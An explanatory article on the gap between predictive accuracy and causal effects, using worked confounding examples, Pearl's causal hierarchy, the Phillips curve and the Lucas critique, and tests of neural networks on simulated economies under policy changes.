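# Why accurate predictive AI models can give bad advice about interventions

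## What a prediction tells you and what a decision needs

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates an unknown outcome from things already observed. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients will die within a year, schools to estimate which pupils will drop out, and companies to estimate which customers will leave. The models usually learn from observational data, which are records of cases where nobody assigned the treatment as part of a study. Their builders judge them mainly by how closely the estimates match outcomes in records not used for training.

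People often consult a predictive model to decide whether to act, for example whether to prescribe a drug or offer a discount. An intervention sets a variable to a value, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Its treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the outcome without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that causal inference, the study of such effects, requires assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis, which describes only which things occur together. A model can therefore forecast an outcome very accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted to change it.

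### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work with one who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs to know only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even an accurate forecast cannot show.

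The same contrast appears in a small piece of calculus. Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the decision, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which the policymaker knows how to calculate once X₀ and Y are known. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is useful in a downpour and a nuisance in sunshine, so evaluating this term requires predicting Y. Kleinberg and colleagues label it "prediction". They label the product that follows "causation", because it multiplies the action's effect on the outcome by the value of that change. Only the prediction term remains for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain and so makes ∂Y/∂X₀ zero. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero, leaving only the causation term.

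Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit. The researchers fitted a model of mortality to 65,395 operations from 2010, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers estimated that giving the operations in that tenth to eligible, lower-risk patients who had gone without would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year.

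This is a persuasive case for prediction, but it takes a lot of causal knowledge for granted. The paper treats the benefits of joint replacement as already established by other research. It leaves out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused them. It also checks whether the riskiest patients might have had the most to gain, and finds that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections do not vary significantly with predicted risk. Once those questions were answered, the remaining problem was one of prediction. In many decisions, both terms of the derivative are nonzero. A drug, for example, has costs and side effects whose importance depends on how ill the patient will be, and a doctor prescribes it to change how ill the patient will be.

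### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into a three-level hierarchy that "restricts and governs inferences in causal reasoning" (Pearl, 2018).

| Level | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | How does observing X change the estimate of Y? | What does a symptom indicate about a disease? |
| Doing (intervention) | What happens to Y if someone sets X? | If I take an aspirin, will my headache go? |
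| Imagining (counterfactual) | What would Y have been, had X been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places supervised and unsupervised machine learning, which find patterns in fixed datasets, at the level of seeing. It places reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, at the level of doing.

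A structural causal model gives these levels an exact meaning. It has a set of background variables, whose values are determined outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. It also has a set of variables of interest, each with a function that determines its value from some of the other variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input.

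One of their illustrations uses two dice, where X is the sum and Y is the difference. If an observer learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show one and the difference must be zero, so P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. Suppose instead that somebody reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The report doesn't change the dice, so the chance that they match is still one in six. In Pearl's notation, P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6.

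The do-operator in that expression has a precise definition. It replaces the function that normally produces X with a constant and leaves everything else in the model alone, including the distribution of the background variables. On the graph, as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) puts it, this amounts to deleting every arrow that points into X. Seeing X = x is evidence about whatever brought X about, and that evidence bears on Y. Once someone has set X by hand, the value of X is no longer evidence about anything upstream, and any remaining change in Y must have come through X. (Leaving every other function as it was is itself an assumption, and it can fail when people change their behaviour in response to a policy.)

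### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a dataset records two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. X equals 1 in half of the records. Y equals 1 in 80% of the records where X = 1 and in 20% of those where X = 0. Out of every hundred records, forty have both variables at 1, forty have both at 0, and twenty have one of each. At least two quite different processes could produce these figures.

In the causal world, chance sets X, and Y then copies X four times out of five. In the coin world, X has no effect on Y. A hidden fair coin influences both, so that X always matches the coin and Y matches it four times out of five. The coin is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so creates a correlation between them that does not come from the treatment's effect.

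In either world, the best forecast from X is that Y equals X, which is right 80% of the time. Someone who can set X and wants Y to be 1 also needs to know how setting X affects Y. In the causal world, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8 and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is 0.2, so the treatment effect is 0.6. In the coin world, setting X cuts the arrow from the coin to X, but Y still follows the coin, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the effect is zero. Setting X to 1 because the forecasting model predicts Y=1 would therefore help in the causal world but have no effect in the coin world, even though the model is the same in both.

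### A drug that looks harmful

Confounding can also turn an effect upside down. Imagine a thousand patients, half with severe disease and half with mild disease. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug helps everybody somewhat: it cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. The records look like this:

| | Treated | Untreated |
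|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 patients, 120 deaths (30%) | 100 patients, 40 deaths (40%) |
| Mild | 100 patients, 5 deaths (5%) | 400 patients, 40 deaths (10%) |
| All | 500 patients, 125 deaths (25%) | 500 patients, 80 deaths (16%) |

A model given only who took the drug will correctly predict a higher death rate among treated patients, 25% compared with 16% for untreated patients. An insurer could use that prediction to set aside money for next year's deaths, as long as doctors kept prescribing the drug in the same way. But withdrawing the drug because of it would be a serious mistake. If every patient received the drug, 150 of the severe cases and 25 of the mild ones would die, or 17.5% of all patients. If nobody received it, 200 severe cases and 50 mild ones would die, or 25%.

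The general rule behind this arithmetic follows from the definition of the do-operator. Write Z for severity, X for the drug and Y for death. Severity influences both who gets the drug and who dies, and the drug influences who dies, so the probability of any combination of the three is a product:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

The middle factor, P(x | z), is the doctors' prescribing habit. An intervention that gives everyone the drug overrides that habit, so the factor drops out while the other two stay as they were. Summing over the levels of severity then gives the adjustment formula:

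P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability has almost the same form:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

The two death rates differ only in how much weight they give to severe cases. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients, so the observed death rate in that group is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. They make up 50% of the whole population, so the death rate if everyone took the drug would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

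Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a drug looks better in the records than it would be if everyone took it. In their invented population, a quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among resistant patients but lowers it from 30% to zero among everyone else. Doctors cannot observe resistance, but they prescribe mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people in this population develop. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. Under the doctors' own rule about 44% survive, because the drug goes mostly to people it helps.

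In the same example, imagining adds estimates of what would have happened to the same patients under the other treatment. Among patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it. Among those who went without it and survived, about 89% would have died had they taken it. No experiment can measure these proportions directly, because nobody can go back and give the same patient the other treatment, but a fully specified structural model implies exact values for them. Most decisions about what to do next need only the level of doing. Wu and Wang (2026) similarly argue in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that quantities such as the share of patients whom a treatment harms can be useful, but need not improve a decision when averages under each treatment already answer the question.

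### From observations to effects

The most direct way to learn an effect is to intervene. A randomized trial assigns treatment by coin toss instead of by the doctors' habit, so treatment is unrelated to severity or anything else about the patient. If a trial enrolled the thousand patients above and treated half at random, each group would contain about 250 severe and 250 mild cases. About 17.5% of the treated group and 25% of the untreated group would die, and comparing these rates would show the true effect. The investigators would not need to measure severity or even know that it mattered. The statistics blog post *Are predictive models enough?* points out that a randomized experiment does not require a correct model of how patients' characteristics affect the outcome.

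Trials are often impossible, though. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which no one may induce to see what happens to the fetus. Without a trial, researchers have to identify the effect, which means showing that it can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. The adjustment formula identifies the effect of the drug if severity is the only confounder. More generally, it works for any set of variables Z that meets Pearl's back-door criterion. The set must contain no variable that X influences, and it must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

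The comparison also requires that some people receive each treatment, which Wu and Wang list as the overlap condition. If doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients from whom to calculate the 40% that the formula needs.

*Are predictive models enough?* considers a good model of every variable in terms of all the others, with none missing. Such a model contains the numbers needed for the adjustment formula, but it doesn't show which variables to adjust for, and adjusting for all of them can be wrong. The post cites a study of heart disease and perfluoroalkyl compounds, a family of industrial chemicals, that adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. These are plausible routes by which the chemicals might damage the heart. Comparing only people with the same blood pressure removes whatever harm the chemicals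 do by raising blood pressure.

A subtler mistake is to adjust for a variable that is caused by two unmeasured factors, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome. Among people with the same value of that variable, a high value of one factor tends to go with a low value of the other. Adjusting for the variable therefore creates a correlation between the two factors, which biases the estimated effect of the treatment. Leaving the variable out avoids this bias. According to the post, good real examples of this mistake are very hard to find, while examples of the blood-pressure mistake are apparently much easier to find.

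Identification can sometimes succeed even when an important confounder is missing from the data. Suppose that X affects Y only by way of a measured variable Z, and that the hidden confounder influences X and Y but not Z. An analyst can then estimate how X changes Z, estimate how Z changes Y while adjusting for X, and chain the two together:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) × P(x′)

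This is the front-door formula. Both it and the back-door criterion follow from Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for exchanging or removing interventions in a probability expression when the graph permits it. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that if a given graph and observational data determine an effect, some sequence of these rules will turn it into an expression containing only observed quantities. However, somebody has to supply the graph.

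### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can do without that input. For a given structural causal model, one level of the hierarchy "collapses" into the level below if every other model that matches it on all the lower-level probabilities also matches it on all the higher-level ones. Data from the lower level would then answer every higher-level question. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all models no such collapse occurs.

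"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. The models in which some collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one of them, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half. Such models do exist, however. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X, observations and experiments are together enough to answer every counterfactual question about the pair.

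These exceptions concern only the step from doing to imagining. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing, which is the one that matters when a predictive model informs a decision. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states that observational probabilities never determine all the interventional ones, in any model, unless someone adds assumptions.

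The construction behind this generalizes the coin world. If any variable in the true model depends on another, we can build a rival model with the same observational probabilities in which one hidden variable determines all the observed variables and none of them affects another. If no variable in the true model depends on another, a rival model can include an effect that does not show up in the data.

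A zero correlation does not prove that a treatment has no effect, just as a strong correlation does not prove that it has a strong one. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery look like two independent coin flips. Half of the patients are treated, and half of each group recovers. A useless treatment would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear if every untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with treatment, and the treatment made no difference to anyone else. In that case, treating everyone would help a quarter of all patients and raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

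More data of the same kind would not help, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the observational probabilities. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information can be missing. It constructs a family of systems with n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of n. This family was chosen as a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary systems. The problem also extends to decisions made in sequence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives pairs of environments that look identical to an observer but respond differently to an agent's actions.

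None of this makes causal inference impossible, and Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading the theorem that way. What it excludes is inference from observational data alone. An experiment gets around it by supplying data from the level of doing, and a causal graph gets around it by ruling out some of the rival models. (Whether the theorem constrains a language model, whose training text includes published reports of experiments, is a separate question.)

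The two worlds show that conclusions about the effect of X depend on assumptions. An analyst who assumes only that Y lies between 0 and 1 can still bound the effect by filling in the unseen outcomes in the least and most favourable ways. The economist Charles Manski introduced these bounds to causal inference in 1990. For the data above, they are −0.2 and 0.8. As *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes, the interval always has width 1 and always contains zero, so it cannot show whether a treatment helps or hurts. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such an effect partially identified, because the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it.

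If we also assume that X never lowers Y for anyone, the bottom of the range rises to zero. If we further assume that, whichever value X were set to for everyone, the cases that actually have X = 1 would have an average Y at least as high as the rest, the top falls to 0.6. The coin world is then at the bottom of the range and the causal world is at the top. Narrowing the range to a single number requires a further assumption, such as that nothing influences both X and Y.

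These assumptions have to rest largely on knowledge of the subject, such as how doctors prescribe or what a drug does in the body. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that some have testable implications, and recommends dropping any that the data contradict. Confirming them is harder. Ibeling and Icard proved that no assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experimental results can be verified statistically, even with every conceivable experiment.

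### Why held-out accuracy cannot separate the worlds

The standard check on a predictive model is to test it on held-out data, records that its builders set aside during training. This test detects memorization well, but it doesn't protect against confounding, because the held-out records come from the same system running in the same way.

Each combination of X and Y occurs as often in the causal world as in the coin world, so any score computed from the two variables has the same expected value in both, however large the test set. In both worlds, the best forecast is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, is 0.16. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it (counting ties as half), is 0.8. An analyst who knew only that one of the two worlds was real, and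 had to give a single figure for the effect of X, could minimize the largest possible error by answering 0.3, but would be off by 0.3 in either world.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose several causal models fit the observational data, and take the two whose predictions about interventions differ most. For any learning method, at least one of the models that fit the data would, if true, make the method's expected error about interventions at least half that difference. If the models differ only in situations that never arise without an intervention, more observational data does not reduce this minimum error, and no held-out test detects it.

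They also demonstrated the problem with image classifiers. They trained neural networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, coloured so that the ink's hue was correlated with the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers then edited one digit at a time, breaking the link between hue and shape, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases. Labels based purely on hue would have disagreed with the shape labels just as often.

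A series of edits did tell the candidate explanations apart, because the edits were chosen so that the remaining explanations predicted different answers. On average, 13.6 edits per image were enough to establish what a network was responding to, provided that the true explanation was among the original candidates. When it was not, the guarantee could fail without warning, although twenty more edits chosen at random exposed 69% of the failures. The two worlds are even easier to tell apart. When we set X to 1 in a hundred new cases, Y will equal 1 in about eighty of them if X is the cause, and in about fifty if the coin is.

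## Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

In the examples so far, an intervention changes one variable and everything else works as before. But when economic policy changes, people often notice and change their behaviour. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship between unemployment and the growth of wages or prices.

### The curve as a menu

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of wages and unemployment in the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1957. He found that wages rose faster when unemployment was lower. Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, noted that the relationship for 1861–1913 fitted the years 1913–48 and 1948–57 about as well, with minor exceptions. A model builder today would call this a successful test on held-out data, and a hard one, since the later years included two world wars.

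Samuelson and Solow then plotted the American figures. The points were widely scattered and most of the 1930s did not fit, but in other periods wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Wages could grow by about 2.5% a year, in line with productivity, without pushing up prices, so the two economists redrew the curve to show price inflation. They described the result as a "menu of choice". On this curve, prices were stable at about 5.5% unemployment, and inflation was about 4.5% at 3% unemployment.

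They called these numbers guesses and limited them to the next few years. The American curve had already moved once. Before the 1930s, wages stopped rising when unemployment reached 4 or 5%, but by the 1950s this seemed to take about 8%. They also warned that policy might move the curve again. A long period of weak demand might improve the trade-off by lowering people's expectations of inflation, or worsen it by leaving more workers permanently unemployable.

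### The objection from expectations

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that any trade-off between inflation and unemployment would be temporary. Firms and workers agree wages with some rate of inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour turns out cheaper than planned and firms hire more people. Once everybody expects the higher inflation, they build it into wages and the extra jobs disappear. Phelps treated the government's choice as one between lower unemployment today and better options later.

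A small example shows how this can mislead someone with perfect data. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, always follows this rule:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years inflation moves unpredictably around an average of 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Putting 2 into the rule gives the line that an analyst would find in the records:

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

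The line fits every observation exactly, including any that the analyst sets aside for testing. It implies that a government willing to accept 6% inflation can have 4% unemployment.

In the first year of the new policy, while people still expect 2% inflation, unemployment falls to 4%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 6% and inflation remains at 6%. To keep unemployment at 4%, the government has to keep inflation four points higher than people expect, which means 10% when they expect 6%, and 14% when they expect 10%. If it abandons the policy and brings inflation back to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 8%.

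Unlike a confounded estimate, the fitted line gives the correct effect of a one-year surprise in inflation, which is what the do-operator describes if expectations stay as they were. It gives the wrong effect for a lasting policy, because such a policy changes expected inflation, which never varied in the data. King and Watson (1994) make the general point that if a sample contains no permanent changes in inflation, nobody can work out the effect of changing its trend without a full model of how people behave.

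The example assumes that surprises affect unemployment, which is open to question. In *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, Humphrey (1986) distinguishes three long-standing views: that the trade-off is permanent, that it lasts until expectations catch up, and that the relationship is purely statistical and of no use to policy even in the short run.

### What happened in the 1970s

Official US statistics give these annual averages:

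| Year | Consumer price inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 1969 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 1980 | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| 1983 | 3.2% | 9.6% |

Until 1969, inflation and unemployment in the United States roughly followed Samuelson and Solow's menu. Then both rose. By 1975, unemployment was well above the level that the menu associated with stable prices, yet prices were rising by 9% a year. Twelve-month inflation peaked at close to 15% in March 1980, according to Economic Historian's *The Great Inflation of the 1970s* (2024).

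Expectations moved broadly as Phelps and Friedman had feared. In *Falling Behind the Curve* (2009), Levin and Taylor found from surveys and financial market data that long-run inflation expectations rose markedly from 1965 to 1969, levelled off in the mid-1970s and rose fast from 1977 to 1980. Bringing inflation down also brought high unemployment, as in the worked example. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) tightened policy sharply under Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979. Inflation fell by more than six percentage points during the recession of 1981–82 (Congressional Research Service, *Back to the Future?*), but unemployment came down slowly.

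Oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and higher energy prices can raise inflation and unemployment together without any change in expectations. The figures therefore show that the earlier trade-off between inflation and unemployment did not last, but not how much of the shift came from people learning to expect inflation.

### How far policymakers relied on it

Many accounts blame the Great Inflation partly on the Phillips curve. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* (2024) describes a general belief that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting modestly higher inflation. The St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012) attributes much the same view to Federal Reserve officials in the 1960s. In *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, Romer and Romer (2002) examined the reasons behind key policy decisions and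 concluded that policymakers in the 1960s worked with a "deeply flawed model". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds that people largely ignored Samuelson and Solow's caveats.

The historian of economics James Forder disputes most of this. *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* (Forder, 2010) reviews what other economists wrote about the 1960 paper at the time. Most cited it as evidence that full employment and stable prices were hard to combine, or that the American curve was unstable. Two economists commenting on the paper in 1960 objected that inflation would not hold steady if a government used it to reduce unemployment. Clear claims that Samuelson and Solow had persuaded economists that the trade-off was usable appeared only in 1977, after Friedman began telling the history that way. In *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2014), Forder reports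 almost no sign, in theoretical work or in government, that the trade-off promoted inflationary policy.

Reviewers differ on how much of this they accept. Goutsmedt, in *James Forder, Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, finds the documentary evidence convincing but asks what then explains the inflation. Goodhart (2018), in *Myths and macro*, is less persuaded about policy. He recalls that economists in the British civil service knew the Phillips curve analysis in the 1960s, but nobody argued for creating more inflation to cut unemployment. Discussions started from the claim that the unemployment needed for stable prices was unacceptable. If the forecast then showed too much inflation, officials turned to direct controls on wages and prices.

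The American evidence is mixed even within a single account. Meltzer (2006), in *From Inflation to More Inflation*, writes that many policymakers accepted a permanent trade-off, but also that William McChesney Martin, the Federal Reserve's chairman until 1970, forbade staff to make econometric forecasts until about 1966. The Federal Reserve was therefore probably not choosing points from an estimated curve in those years, although its officials may well have believed in a trade-off more loosely. Other explanations of the inflation do not require such a curve. *America's Peacetime Inflation* argues that nobody in charge before Volcker gave stopping inflation a high enough priority. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* (2008) describes research that attributes the inflation to mistaken estimates by the Federal Reserve's staff.

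The evidence therefore seems to support a general belief in the trade-off more than deliberate use of the menu. Better curve-fitting might not have helped anyway. In *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, Hoover (2015) rejects the suggestion that formal regression estimates in 1960 would have changed policy.

### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s economists were using large forecasting models, with equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, to compare policies. When they used these models to test the claim of Phelps and Friedman, the results consistently went against it: the simulations showed a lasting trade-off. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such tests were beside the point. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, starts from the form that all these models share:

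yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy (such as a tax rate), ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To evaluate a policy, the economist puts a different series of x into the equation and calculates the resulting y. This works only if F and θ stay the same when the policy changes.

Lucas gives a reason to expect that they won't. The equations summarize decisions by households and firms, such as how much to save or whether to buy a machine. These decisions depend on what people expect to happen, and sensible expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. The estimated θ therefore mixes lasting features of the economy, such as people's tastes and the available technology, with people's responses to the policy in force when the data were collected. A new policy changes those responses and therefore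 changes θ, so Lucas writes it as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule. Economists call the lasting features policy-invariant, or "deep", parameters, and they call the argument the Lucas critique.

Lucas's argument holds even when the estimates are accurate. He grants that an economist might know the true equations under the old policy, but argues that different equations would be true under the new one.

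His model of the Phillips curve shows where the changes come from. Each firm sees the price in its own market but cannot tell how much of a rise reflects demand for its product and how much is general inflation. It produces more only in response to the part it attributes to its own market. Let τ² be the variance of market-specific price movements and σ² the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level. A firm then attributes a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any unexpected price change to its own market. If the variances are equal, the share is a half. If erratic policy makes σ² three times τ², the share falls to a quarter, and output responds half as strongly to the same unexpected price change. A new policy can therefore change the slope of the curve as well as its position.

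The model also shows why the simulations kept finding a trade-off. Suppose, in the earlier example, that inflation tends to persist from one year to the next, and that people have learned to forecast it well. They expect 1% plus half of last year's inflation. Substituting this into the original rule gives:

unemployment = 6.5 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.25 × last year's inflation

A careful analyst includes last year's inflation to allow for slow adjustment. To find the long-run effect, the analyst sets this year's inflation equal to last year's, which gives unemployment = 6.5 − 0.25 × inflation. At 6% inflation, this implies that unemployment stays at 5% permanently. But the calculation assumes that people expect 4% inflation every year while prices rise by 6%. People who noticed this mistake would stop making it, and unemployment would return to 6%.

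Lucas applies the same reasoning to tax credits for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of these credits by treating each one as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy sooner. With a cost of capital of 14% and annual depreciation of 15%, Lucas calculates that a credit which comes and goes frequently would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and a slower response would probably make them smaller. The standard method could therefore understate a policy's effect as well as exaggerate it.

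Other economists had made the central point before Lucas. Ragnar Frisch set out the logic in 1938. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo compared such equations to a measured relationship between a car's throttle and its speed on a flat, dry road, which is accurate and useful until something changes in the engine. Lucas credits Jacob Marschak, who wrote in 1953 about measurement for policy and for prediction, as well as Frank Knight, John Muth and Friedman.

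### Accurate in the short run

Lucas praised the models' forecasting record, expected it to improve, and argued that "the features which lead to success in short-term forecasting" have nothing to do with evaluating policy.

Lucas observed that forecasters largely ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors all had the same sign. These habits make sense if the model's parameters, θ, drift slowly, because a forecaster who keeps correcting for small changes will usually be about right next quarter. Over longer periods the changes accumulate, so even a model with very small short-term errors may be useless for predicting the long-term effects of a policy. In Lucas's account, Phillips curves of the time roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation but missed the shift that it later caused.

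Some policies make even short-term forecasts inaccurate. If a government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary, households have little reason to cut their spending in line with their reduced income. The usual relationship between income and spending therefore changes at once.

This part of the argument also applies to machine learning. *Predictive economics* (Pereira, 2025) defends predictive accuracy as a scientific goal in its own right, and notes that machine-learning forecasts adapted quickly to the COVID-19 shock because their users could retrain them. Pereira also accepts that the Lucas critique still applies when a policy regime changes and people adapt. Retraining requires data from after the change, which a government doesn't have when it is choosing between policies.

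### Replies to the critique

Lucas accepted that economists could still compare policies if the government follows a stable rule that people understand, because they can then try to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule. One early attempt, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, simulated different rates of money growth in two existing US models, letting expectations adjust to each rate. Many economists went further and built models directly from the choices of households and firms.

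It is unclear whether these "structural" models escape the problem. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses a finding by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that the strategy of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own objection. Rational people would have given some probability to a change of rule before it happened, and their past behaviour would reflect that. An economist who assumes that everybody expected the old rule to last will therefore misread the data. A parameter described as "deep" is also policy-invariant only if the model is right about what people want and what firms can produce.

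Another reply is that the critique may be correct but unimportant in practice. Several Keynesian economists checked whether their equations had shifted when policy changed, and generally concluded that something else explained the 1970s. Some kept equations in which inflation responds slowly to its own past and added supply shocks such as oil prices. Such results can show that a particular policy change did little damage to a particular equation, but they are weaker evidence about a policy that nobody has tried.

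The econometrician Christopher Sims, who did much to develop statistical models that lack a full theory of behaviour, defended using them for modest policy changes. If a central bank sets interest rates slightly higher than usual for a few months, people may see this as ordinary variation and still expect the bank to follow its usual rule. If they do, their past responses remain a reasonable guide. The same reasoning applies to the government in the worked example that surprises people once.

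Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply this defence and show its limits. Their central bank must choose interest rates at the start of 2006 for the next eight quarters, using a model estimated on US data up to the end of 2005. In one version, each quarter's rate surprises the public, which still expects the historical rule. The best path in this version requires large surprises for several quarters in a row, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised.

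In the other version, the bank announces its path in advance, and Kitagawa and Martinalli build on recent work that uses past news about future policy. In a large class of linear models, people respond to the interest rate path they expect, whichever rule produced it. If economists can measure how the economy responded to news about rates one quarter ahead, two quarters ahead and so on, they can combine these responses to reproduce the expectations a new rule would create. This deals with the Lucas critique without a complete model of household behaviour, but it requires several separate kinds of policy news. Kitagawa and Martinalli identify three, which determine the expected path only at some dates.

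They also find that advice can be bad even when the causal assumptions hold, because economists commonly estimate the effects of policy and then choose the best policy as if those estimates were exact. The alternative is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss across all the effects that the data leave plausible. In simulations, the common method's typical shortfall from the best possible policy was almost eight times as large as the alternative's when policy came as a surprise, and three times as large when the bank announced it.

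### Testing neural networks on simulated economies

History rarely shows what would have happened under another policy, but a simulated economy can. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) uses simulated economies to build DSGE-Gym, a set of tests for systems that learn how an economy moves. DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models are the standard type of structural model, in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks hit the economy. When the policy rule changes, a computer solves the model again to find how everyone's behaviour changes, while the deep parameters stay fixed by assumption.

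Xu simulated eight such economies, with between 11 and 230 variables, and trained five learning systems on the resulting data: a linear regression, a simple neural network and three more flexible networks designed for sequences, two of them based on the transformer architecture behind today's language models. Each system predicted the economy's next state from its current state and the shocks about to hit it. In familiar conditions their errors were very small, about 0.004 to 0.08 on a scale where 1 is roughly a variable's normal spread.

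Xu then tested them under shocks five times the usual size. In the simplest economy, the more flexible systems did much worse. The errors of the three sequence networks rose to between 3.3 and 3.8, while the simple network's error was 0.38 and the linear regression's was 0.25. The policy rule stayed the same, so this was a test of extrapolation to unfamiliar conditions.

The tests closest to Lucas's argument change the rule but keep the shocks normal. The table shows the range of errors across the five systems, first after training only on the old rule and then after training on simulations that also included altered rules and larger shocks.

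| Economy | New policy | Trained on old rule | Trained on wider simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69–2.91 | 0.02–0.30 |
| Job search | More generous unemployment benefit | 3.35–5.68 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Climate | Carbon tax | 4.56–6.91 | 0.09–0.31 |
| Firm entry | Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.90–18.88 | 0.03–0.72 |
| Sticky prices | Interest rates respond more to inflation | 0.19–0.21 | 0.06–0.14 |
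| Two household types | Stronger control of public debt and spending | 0.25–0.28 | 0.03–0.27 |
| Two countries | Interest rates respond to the exchange rate | 0.16–0.27 | 0.07–0.24 |
| Euro area and US (230 variables) | Interest rates respond more to inflation | 0.09–0.19 | 0.03–0.42 |

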